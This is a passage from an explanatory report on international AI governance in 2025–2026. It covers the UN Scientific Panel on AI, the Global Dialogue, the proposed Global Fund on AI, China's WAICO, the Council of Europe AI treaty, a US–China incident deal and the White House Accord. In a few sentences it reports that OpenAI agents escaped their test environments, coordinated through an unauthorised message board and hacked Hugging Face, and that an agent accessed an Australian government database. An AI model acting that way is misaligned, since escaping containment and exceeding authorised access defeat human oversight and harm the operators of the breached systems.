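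That review may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. It will take place during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, but the first Panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly could therefore close the Panel before those terms end. The resolution sets no end date for either body, so both would presumably continue if the Assembly made no decision.

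### What governments left out

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom Guterres appointed in 2023, came up with the idea for both bodies. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, also proposed a global AI fund, a network to train officials and researchers, common standards for AI data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate all of this, according to IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. The advisory body wanted the Dialogue to meet twice a year.

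Governments accepted the Panel and a yearly Dialogue but created no AI office. On the fund, they asked Guterres only to suggest "innovative voluntary financing options".

They then spent months negotiating the resolution itself. The second revised draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* differs from both the fourth, circulated in July 2025, and the final text.

| | Second revision | Fourth revision | Final text |
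|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates disclose conflicts of interest | encouraged | required | required |
| Nominations by governments | "due consideration" | not mentioned | "due consideration" |
| Voluntary contributions | no duty to publish | public | public |
| Agreement on AI governance | a chapter in the Compact review | a negotiated declaration | "common understandings" after consultations |
| Review of both bodies | required | optional | optional |
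| Support from the UN Secretariat | existing resources | existing resources | existing resources |

Governments strengthened some parts of the text and weakened others. They made disclosure compulsory for the Panel's members and decided that its donors should be public. But they gave up the negotiated declaration, which would have given them agreed wording to quote to one another later, whereas consultations can end in something much vaguer.

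The only point common to all three versions was that the work be funded "within existing resources", a common UN phrase for approving a task without raising anyone's dues. The Secretariat must take staff from other work or find donors, and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to help. Voting for it therefore cost governments nothing, at a time when the UN could not pay for its existing work.

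### Independence from governments, companies and the UN

Tony Oweke negotiated the resolution for a bloc of 134 developing countries. According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and play a larger role in nominating experts. Developed countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel.

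Both positions were reasonable. Few researchers from poor countries work at the leading AI companies or universities, so a panel chosen by reputation alone might have consisted mostly of Americans and Europeans. But governments had used their role in the IPCC to delay its work and remove unwelcome findings, and they could do the same to an AI panel. Developed countries got most of what they wanted, because no assembly of governments supervises the Panel or approves its reports. Developing countries secured a geographical balance among the members and "due consideration" for governments' nominees.

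Excluding governments also left the Panel without rules of procedure. At the IPCC, member governments decide how authors deal with conflicts of interest, review drafts and settle disagreements. Oweke writes that negotiators could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and so adopted a vague text out of "political expediency". The experts had to work out their own procedures while writing their first report, and few of them knew how the UN works.

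Negotiators agreed much more easily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, but by Oweke's count, four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. They bring knowledge that outsiders lack, as industry engineers do on the ozone treaty's technology panel. But the ozone engineers were helping to carry out cuts that governments had already agreed, whereas the rules for AI are still undecided and AI companies have an interest in shaping them.

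Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for a shrinking pool of donations, lobby governments to widen their mandates, and interpret rules to suit themselves. For this reason, governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) alone, and the resolution calls for help from across the UN system.

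In practice, ODET still leads. Its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, which also includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The *FAQ* also states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

The ITU soon gave an example of the rivalry Oweke had described when it scheduled the first meeting of its own AI for Good Global Commission for 8 July 2026, the day after the first Dialogue ended in the same city. Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Rwandan president Paul Kagame would chair the commission, and its members included the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic, Common Dreams reported. The commission and the Panel have different purposes, but they will compete for the attention of the same ministers and donors.

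### From consensus to 117 votes against two

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025 because no country, including the United States, asked for one. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States called the Panel an overreach and voted against the appointments. Paraguay also voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 117 countries voted in favour, including China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia. The other 72 UN member states did not vote.

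The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reported the American objections, made by Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, who said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". She said the United States would work with like-minded countries and would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine had a narrower complaint about a Russian expert on the list.

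Guterres replied that the Panel would give every country independent scientific advice, whatever its technological capacity. He had chosen the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after ODET, the ITU and UNESCO reviewed them. The UN has published the selection criteria, which include expertise and a balance of regions and sexes, but it has not explained why he chose particular candidates, so the American complaint about transparency is partly justified.

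The Panel cannot set rules or even recommend them, so the charge that the UN was dictating AI policy makes much more sense as a prediction than as a description of the Panel. In November 2026 Guterres asked governments to discuss a framework that would include independent oversight of advanced AI models, and he cited the Panel's work at the same summit. A government that opposes such oversight has reason to resist the first steps towards it. Supporters could answer that the Panel's reports give governments evidence for rejecting bad rules as well as for adopting good ones.

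The resolution did not change between August and February, so American policy probably did. The United States was by then withdrawing from many other international bodies. Approving a list of names also made the Panel more concrete than a resolution about procedure had. The American vote did not stop the Panel, and two American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on it. But most leading AI companies are based in the United States, and its open rejection of the Panel makes the Panel easier for them to ignore.

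### A report in under three months

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Guterres had promised a report in time for the July Dialogue. The members settled the structure of the report at a retreat in Madrid in April, which left them less than three months to write it.

Bengio explained the panel's working method to the General Assembly in June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members split into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to jobs, human rights and child safety. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions. Most members attended two or three online meetings a week on top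 of their ordinary jobs, apparently without pay.

The panel published its 59-page preliminary report on 1 July. Its main warning was that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late once the evidence is clear. According to a UN press release (2026), Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. The first full report will follow in 2027.

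The report covered more subjects than the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, but in less depth. Ressa told the Assembly that members from different countries had agreed surprisingly easily on most issues. She said the text gave "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" because 40 people had to accept it.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized the Panel's consensus in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The Panel's members noted that none of them endorsed every point, but did not show where they disagreed. Tucker and colleagues believe that the Panel's mandate requires it to record disagreements. Resolution 79/325 contains no such requirement, but a government choosing a policy would still benefit from knowing which findings divided the experts.

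They also found that the Panel used evidence inconsistently. Its members warned that companies often test their own models, but then relied heavily on such tests to describe what AI can do. This is hard to avoid, because the Panel has no laboratory and a company may be the only one to have tested its newest model. The members could still have said which results came from developers and how much they trusted those results.

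Other critics objected to the report's focus. Tucker and colleagues could not tell why it gave so much space to catastrophic risks and so little to the harm that existing systems already cause. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the report's definition of AI, which leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He feared that governments would copy the definition into policy, although he noted that the report elsewhere attributes most harm to decisions about design and deployment.

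An incident in July 2026 gave the members some support on catastrophic risk. A group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Panel described the incident in a thematic brief in September, as ministers gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The IPCC could not have done this in two months, because governments must approve its summaries. This speed is the clearest benefit so far of keeping governments out of the drafting.

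### Who pays for the Panel

At the press conference in February, a South African journalist, Sherwin Bryce-Pease, reminded Guterres that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Dialogue, and asked how an organisation without resources could support the Panel from existing resources. Guterres answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" because the whole world had an interest in the work. He also said that members would pay their dues.

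The preliminary report names four donors that had supported the Panel by July: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The UN has not published how much each gave, whether they gave money or services, or what conditions they set. It also has not published the Panel's budget or the size of its secretariat. Naming the donors may satisfy the resolution's requirement that contributions be public, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Panel would survive if one of them stopped contributing.

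The panel probably needs only modest funding, since its members are volunteers who mostly meet online, but it does need some. Bengio called the Madrid retreat vital and asked governments in June to keep paying for such meetings. 117 countries had voted to appoint the members four months earlier, but the report named only three governments as donors.

Small sums from a few donors can also damage trust. Tucker and colleagues stressed that they had no evidence that anyone had captured the Panel. But they found it awkward that a body worried about the power of rich countries and technology firms depends on three rich countries and a fortune made in technology. They proposed pooling the contributions, so that no donor pays for a particular piece of work, and creating a committee that could exclude members from subjects in which they have a stake. AI policy is a small field, and the critics had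 ties of their own to disclose. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

On 25 September 2026 the British news site Byline Times published a more serious accusation. It reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose products the Panel assesses (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). The UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

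Such ties are common in this field because some of the philanthropists who fund research on the dangers of AI were also early donors to, or investors in, OpenAI or Anthropic. They do not show that a donor changed any finding. When the report came out, Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits, a message AI companies are unlikely to welcome. Members must disclose their interests to the UN throughout their terms, but the UN had not published those declarations when the preliminary report appeared. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a public database, while the IPCC keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them. The Panel had no public register, and Tucker and colleagues found no committee to review the declarations.

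### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. By either count, many more countries attended than had endorsed any AI summit's declaration.

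Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He probably meant international forums devoted to AI, since the General Assembly had already adopted several resolutions on the subject. Even so, the Dialogue reached governments that the G7, the OECD and the early summits had left out. Sending a minister to Geneva is also a small political commitment, though a larger one than voting for a resolution.

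Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who chaired the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, had hoped it would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported, referring to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. The result was more modest. On 8 September the two chairs published an 18-page summary with four areas of "emerging convergence", two of which most governments would have accepted before the meeting. These were that AI holds great promise but also carries risks, and that countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

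They differed more over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on international human rights law. The joint statement by the developing countries' bloc and China did not mention human rights, nor did the statements by Japan and Turkey. Three legal scholars who compared the statements for EJIL: Talk! thought access to AI was the subject most likely to produce real commitments, because it came up repeatedly and fits the UN's work on development. The chairs also highlighted the protection of children, which the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes as an opening for practical cooperation.

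According to Joris de Mooij in the same article, the main difficulty is getting countries to agree on anything beyond what they all already accept. Every country can take part in the Dialogue on formally equal terms, which gives it legitimacy but makes agreement harder. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a harder test because its chairs have to produce the common understandings. Most of that work will have to happen in the months before the two days of formal meetings.

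### The Global Fund on AI

The advisory body proposed a fund in 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have at least some skills, data and computing power. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which Guterres issued in July, sets out how the fund might work. It sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that build the most advanced models. The fund would concentrate on countries in the lowest two tiers, whose governments can rarely borrow to build AI capacity because private investors expect too little return.

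Guterres estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up one tier in two to four years. They would spend it on things such as training, shared computers, data in local languages and a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the Fund reached all of them and divided the larger sum equally, each would receive:

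$3 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $33 million

That would pay for a good deal of training, but for very little of the hardware that AI companies now buy by the billion.

The paper offers several ways to raise the money, all of them voluntary. Grants from governments and foundations would come first. Large technology platforms could also donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require:

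$3 billion ÷ 0.0005 = $6 trillion of transactions

At the lower rate, it would take $30 trillion. The paper's model for this is an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But France, the largest source of that money, made the charge a compulsory tax. Companies could choose whether to join the AI scheme, and those that did would give away money that their competitors could keep.

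Another option is to issue bonds, as Gavi does for vaccines. Investors supply money at once, and donors repay them over many years. This helped Gavi expand quickly, but it worked because governments had made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. Bonds make donations available sooner but cannot replace them. The paper also suggests that creditors could cancel part of a poor country's debt if the country spends the same amount on AI, though a government short of money for clinics may not want to commit to buying computers.

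At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). That comparison holds only for companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon. He added that wider use of AI would benefit the companies building it. The companies may well agree, but a company that gives free services directly to a country gets credit and perhaps a new customer, which it would not get by contributing to a pooled fund.

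In July Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the Fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In November he still described it as a proposal. The UN's own tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks one step as complete, the submission of Guterres's paper on financing. The General Assembly has not created the Fund, and there is no public record of any pledge or payment to it.

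A related idea, a UN network on AI skills, has moved faster because it needs less central funding. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training and research centres for it. Each country pays for its own centre and can choose whom it helps.

Donors have also used other routes. Some gave to Current AI, the foundation launched at the Paris summit. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have begun carrying out their "AI 10 Billion" initiative, starting in five countries, according to Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. A development bank already has capital, staff and borrowers, so it need not wait for the General Assembly. But banks mainly lend, and the Fund is meant for countries that cannot easily repay a loan. By Guterres's count, even a fund that covered all of Africa might leave out 48 vulnerable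 states elsewhere.

Some critics doubt that the Fund would help even if donors paid for it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's plans would deepen the dependence on large companies that the Panel warned about. If a country spends its grant on chips and cloud services from American or Chinese companies, much of the money goes back to the countries that lead in AI. McNeil recommends favouring open models that local engineers can adapt. This would reduce licence fees, though countries would still need chips.

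### From five speeches to 128

Governments' interest in AI has grown much faster than their spending on these bodies. In September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Debate, the yearly speeches by national leaders. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

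On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting and argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. On the same day the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

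The United States and China took opposite positions. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China favours a larger international role and is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose binding rules on AI developers through their governments, but either country can veto such rules. The meeting was a briefing, which requires no decision.

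Two months later, at the AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted it ready within a year. He also conceded that the UN and other institutions created after the Second World War were not adequately equipped for the shift of power from states to a few companies.

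Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley made a more concrete proposal, a "kill switch" that would let a small country cut off access to an AI model in an emergency. She said this should be a condition of buying the model. In a video message, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Both proposals use access to customers as leverage, much as the ozone treaty used trade. Barbados is too small a market to impose such terms alone, but a large group of countries might be able to, and they would not need a new UN body.

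The summit's declaration called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also suggested shared regional pools of AI chips, but neither proposal obliged anyone to pay.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so he will not lead the talks he asked for. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical, because Guterres has pushed the subject harder than most member governments. One candidate, the IAEA's Rafael Grossi, is sceptical of global AI governance. The successor will have until about November 2027 to meet Guterres's deadline. By then, the General Assembly will have begun the session in which it may decide whether to keep the Panel.

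## AI agreements made outside the UN

Governments can cooperate on AI without the agreement of all 193 UN members. A few like-minded states can sign a treaty, and one rich sponsor can pay for a whole organisation. Four such attempts date from 2024 to 2026. China founded an organisation in Shanghai, the Council of Europe opened a human rights treaty for signature, the United States and China made a deal on AI incidents, and American companies made promises to their own government. The companies' promises are domestic, but they cover the developers whose behaviour other countries most want to influence.

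### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Twelve of the founders are in Asia and ten in Africa, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Russia and Serbia, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. By November, 38 countries had signed.

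Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister to the signing of the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation outside the UN. WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states.

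CCTV's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists three priorities for WAICO: providing training and technical help to developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. 每日新闻摘录's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026) reports that China's economic planning agency helped run the first meeting of signatories, held the day after the ceremony, and that the agenda included industrial cooperation. WAICO therefore looks more like a development and trade body than a regulator, and CCTV's report says that joining would not place unnecessary limits on countries' own AI development.

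The agreement also covers WAICO's organs, decision-making and membership, but CCTV's summary does not include the voting rules or the scale of dues. Those rules will largely determine how much control China has. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2015, votes depend mainly on money. China holds about 26% of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions alone, since these need 75%. CCTV's report refers to the "sovereign equality" of WAICO's members, which suggests, but does not guarantee, equal votes.

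The organisation did not start operating when the agreement was signed. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was still working to get the organisation running, according to Xinhua. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China.

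### What China offers, and who else could pay

The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists these pledges, none of which is a sum of money for WAICO itself. If China spread the training places evenly over the 134 countries in the UN's bloc of developing countries, each would get:

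5,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 134 ≈ 7 places a year

Seven trained officials could make a real difference to a small ministry, but not to a country the size of Nigeria. Still, China has made a specific offer, while the UN's proposed Global Fund on AI has no public pledges.

Supporters also value WAICO as a place to be heard. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries have far too small a part in it. The point about representation is fair, but founding another organisation may add to the fragmentation. Guterres nevertheless supported WAICO in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

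The United States did not join WAICO, and none of the founders named in these reports belongs to the G7. By contrast, Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 over American objections. WAICO can still be useful without G7 members. For example, it can train officials in Tanzania without American consent. But it can't set rules for American companies, and no other member is rich enough to replace China.

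The UN's scale of assessments gives a rough idea of the imbalance. On that scale China owes 20%, Russia about 2.1% and Brazil about 1.4%. Even if the other 35 members together owed 3%, China's share of WAICO's dues would be:

20 ÷ (20 + 2.1 + 1.4 + 3) ≈ 75%

The IPCC and WHO both suffered when the United States stopped paying, even though it had provided only part of their money. WAICO faces less risk of losing China's support because China hosts the organisation and has staked its prestige on it. The more likely problem is that WAICO will do what China wants. A sponsor with its own AI industry could favour technical standards that suit its companies, and countries that build their public services around those standards would find it expensive to change supplier later. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* treated the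 proposal as a test of whether Beijing could turn economic weight into lasting influence over the rules.

Countries that buy everything from American companies are similarly dependent, and some governments may join WAICO to gain a second supplier. WAICO's support for open-source software could also help them, since a country can keep running a published model even after falling out with China.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

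The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. Its 46 members include all 27 EU countries, but it is separate from the European Union. In 2019 one of its committees began studying whether an AI treaty was feasible, and another started drafting the text in 2022, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. Britain, the EU and the United States signed the treaty in September 2024. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025.

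Parties to the treaty must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The text, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), contains general principles such as transparency and non-discrimination, along with more practical duties. If a welfare office uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, for example, the government must assess the system's risks and try to reduce them. It must also make sure that anyone the system turns down can find out enough to contest the decision and has somewhere to complain. Governments must also consider whether to ban or suspend some uses of AI.

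These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each government may apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. This was a compromise with the United States, which had wanted to leave private business out. The compromise let countries with very different laws sign the same text, but a company's obligations may vary greatly from one party to another.

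The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The research exemption matters most for advanced AI, because developers may face their most serious safety decisions before release. The treaty might still cover a test in which AI agents escape and break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but governments would first have to agree on which tests could interfere with human rights or democracy.

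A conference of the parties will discuss such questions, make recommendations and help settle disputes. Each government must report to it on what it has done within two years of joining. The conference cannot fine a government or inspect a company, but its resources are more secure than those of most AI bodies. The Council of Europe's existing secretariat will support it, and countries outside the Council must contribute to its costs, so it does not have to find donors before it can meet.

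The Council of Europe's AI treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not taken effect by March 2026, according to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU ratify the treaty as a single party (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion*, 2025). This would bring in the whole EU market but count as only one ratification. No EU country signed for itself on the day the treaty opened for signature, so the three Council of Europe members will probably have to come from outside the EU, such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland.

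The United States is unlikely to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention under President Trump. It signed while Joe Biden was president, and in January 2026 Trump told agencies to leave 66 international bodies, including the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law.

A treaty that starts slowly can still succeed. The Council of Europe opened a data protection treaty in 1981 that took more than four years to come into force. It now has 55 parties, including several in Latin America and Africa. General treaties can also lead to specific ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in any chemical, but it committed governments to keep talking, and two years later they agreed on cuts in the Montreal Protocol. The AI treaty could develop in the same way if its parties came to agree on what to limit. So far they have agreed mainly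 to protect people from the misuse of AI. Those protections are valuable in a welfare office, for example, but do little to restrain a company training a dangerous model.

### A deal between the two leaders

In September 2026 the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the most capable models, reached an understanding about AI incidents. New York University's Center on International Cooperation calls the deal "narrow". It created no organisation and set no limit on what either country may build.

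A narrow agreement can still be useful if it addresses a danger both sides recognise. For example, an AI agent built in one country might break into a hospital network or power grid in the other without anyone ordering it to. The victim's government could easily mistake this for a deliberate attack. If the developer's government calls quickly, explains what happened and helps stop the agent, it may prevent retaliation. Neither government has to trust the other's intentions for this to work, since both would lose from an accidental conflict.

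The United States and the Soviet Union made similar deals during the Cold War. In 1972 they signed an agreement on incidents at sea, under which their warships stopped simulating attacks on one another and their navies met every year to discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common without either country giving up any ships, and the meetings continued even when relations were very bad.

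American and Chinese officials have a less encouraging record with crisis lines. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. American officials tend to see crisis lines as a way to prevent accidents, while Chinese officials have often worried that they make it safer for American forces to operate near China. Chinese officials may find AI incidents easier to discuss, because an escaped AI agent is as likely to come from an American laboratory as a Chinese one, and neither country would want it loose.

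Notification also works only if the government knows about the incident. It may not know what happened inside a private laboratory, and a company has reason to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure. The deal would therefore be more useful if both countries required their developers to report incidents promptly.

### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Six days earlier, the American delegate to the Security Council had rejected global governance of AI. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord is not limited to machines that surpass humans.

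On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for carrying out the accord, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

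Outside auditors would clearly improve on the pledges companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which each company interpreted for itself. They can see things inside a company that a UN panel or a foreign government cannot, such as test results from unreleased models. The accord also needs no new international budget, because the companies can easily pay for audits.

A company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The audit firm Arthur Andersen earned large fees from its client Enron, an energy company, and approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. The US Congress then created a board to inspect auditors. AI auditors will also have fewer agreed standards to work from than accountants, who have had more than a century to agree on how to measure profit.

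The accord gives other governments no role. A country such as Kenya or Germany may benefit if audits make American models safer, but it cannot ask to see an auditor's report, object to a weak standard or stop the White House from dropping the scheme. People in other countries use the same models but lack even the limited influence American voters have over the White House.

### Four arrangements compared

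| | Members | Money | Binding force | Reach over leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 countries, including China and Russia | Chinese offers of training and equipment | a treaty that promises no unnecessary limits on AI | Chinese companies at most |
| Council of Europe treaty | signatories include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States | existing secretariat, with contributions from outside parties | binding on countries that ratify, once in force | weak, since research is mostly exempt |
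| US–China deal | two governments | needs very little | no limits on development | both countries' companies, after an incident |
| White House Accord | the US government and American companies | companies can pay for their own audits | voluntary | direct, but only over American companies |

The arrangements that involve the leading developers most closely have the fewest members, partly because a few countries and companies control the technology and can make a deal quickly without asking anyone else. Membership also depends on what oversight those countries and companies will accept. American companies let in auditors under an accord with a government that wants them to succeed, but they would probably resist inspectors from an organisation in which China had a vote.

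The treaty with the most detailed legal duties contains little about the most capable models. So far, no body with a small membership or a rich sponsor has had all three of money, binding rules and access to the leading developers.

### Do many forums weaken the rules?

Critics of this patchwork fear that governments will choose the forum with the weakest requirements. Lawyers call this forum shopping. In the 1980s, for example, when developing countries resisted stronger patent rules at the UN's intellectual property agency, the United States and its allies moved the subject to trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return. They won a binding agreement in 1994. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), argue that fragmentation benefits powerful states, which can move to another forum when they dislike a result, while weaker states lose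 the chance to bargain as a group.

Countries can avoid oversight of AI in a similar way. If the UN asked for independent oversight of AI models, the United States could answer that its companies already had auditors, and China could answer that it was already cooperating through WAICO. Both answers would be true, but neither country would have accepted any outside check. Having many forums is also harder on small countries. The UN's Dialogue is in New York in May 2027 and the AI summit is in Geneva in June, in addition to any meetings WAICO organises in Shanghai. The United States can send a different team to each, but a ministry with two AI specialists has to choose which to attend.

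In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a loose set of overlapping institutions could adapt more easily than a single treaty when countries had different interests and nobody knew which policies would work. If one forum stalls, governments can make progress in another. Events in September 2026 support their argument. The United States would not let the UN govern AI, but in the same month it made a deal with China and obtained promises from its own companies. If the UN had been the only place to cooperate, the United States might have done neither.

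Some countries already treat the forums as compatible. Serbia hosted the first ministerial council of the merged Global Partnership on AI in 2024 and then helped found WAICO. Georgia signed both the Council of Europe's treaty and WAICO's agreement. Both countries may be hedging between rival powers, but they also give each forum members who know what the other is doing.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the case for and against a central AI body in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They thought that a well-designed central body could do better than scattered ones, but that locking in a bad design would be worse than fragmentation. A central body might also be too slow for a fast-moving technology, and strict rules would keep important countries from joining, while lax ones would achieve little.

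Forum shopping is a real danger, as critics say, but it explains little of the present weakness. A government can switch forums to escape strict rules only if another forum has them, and no international forum yet places strict limits on the most advanced AI. The United States did not want UN oversight and would probably have rejected it even if WAICO and the Council of Europe's treaty had never existed. Fragmentation will matter more if one group adopts rules that cost companies money. Its members would then need a way to stop developers from moving elsewhere to avoid those rules. Barbados's idea of attaching safety conditions to sales might do this if the EU adopted it, because the EU's market is large enough to matter to developers.

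## What the cases have in common and where they differ

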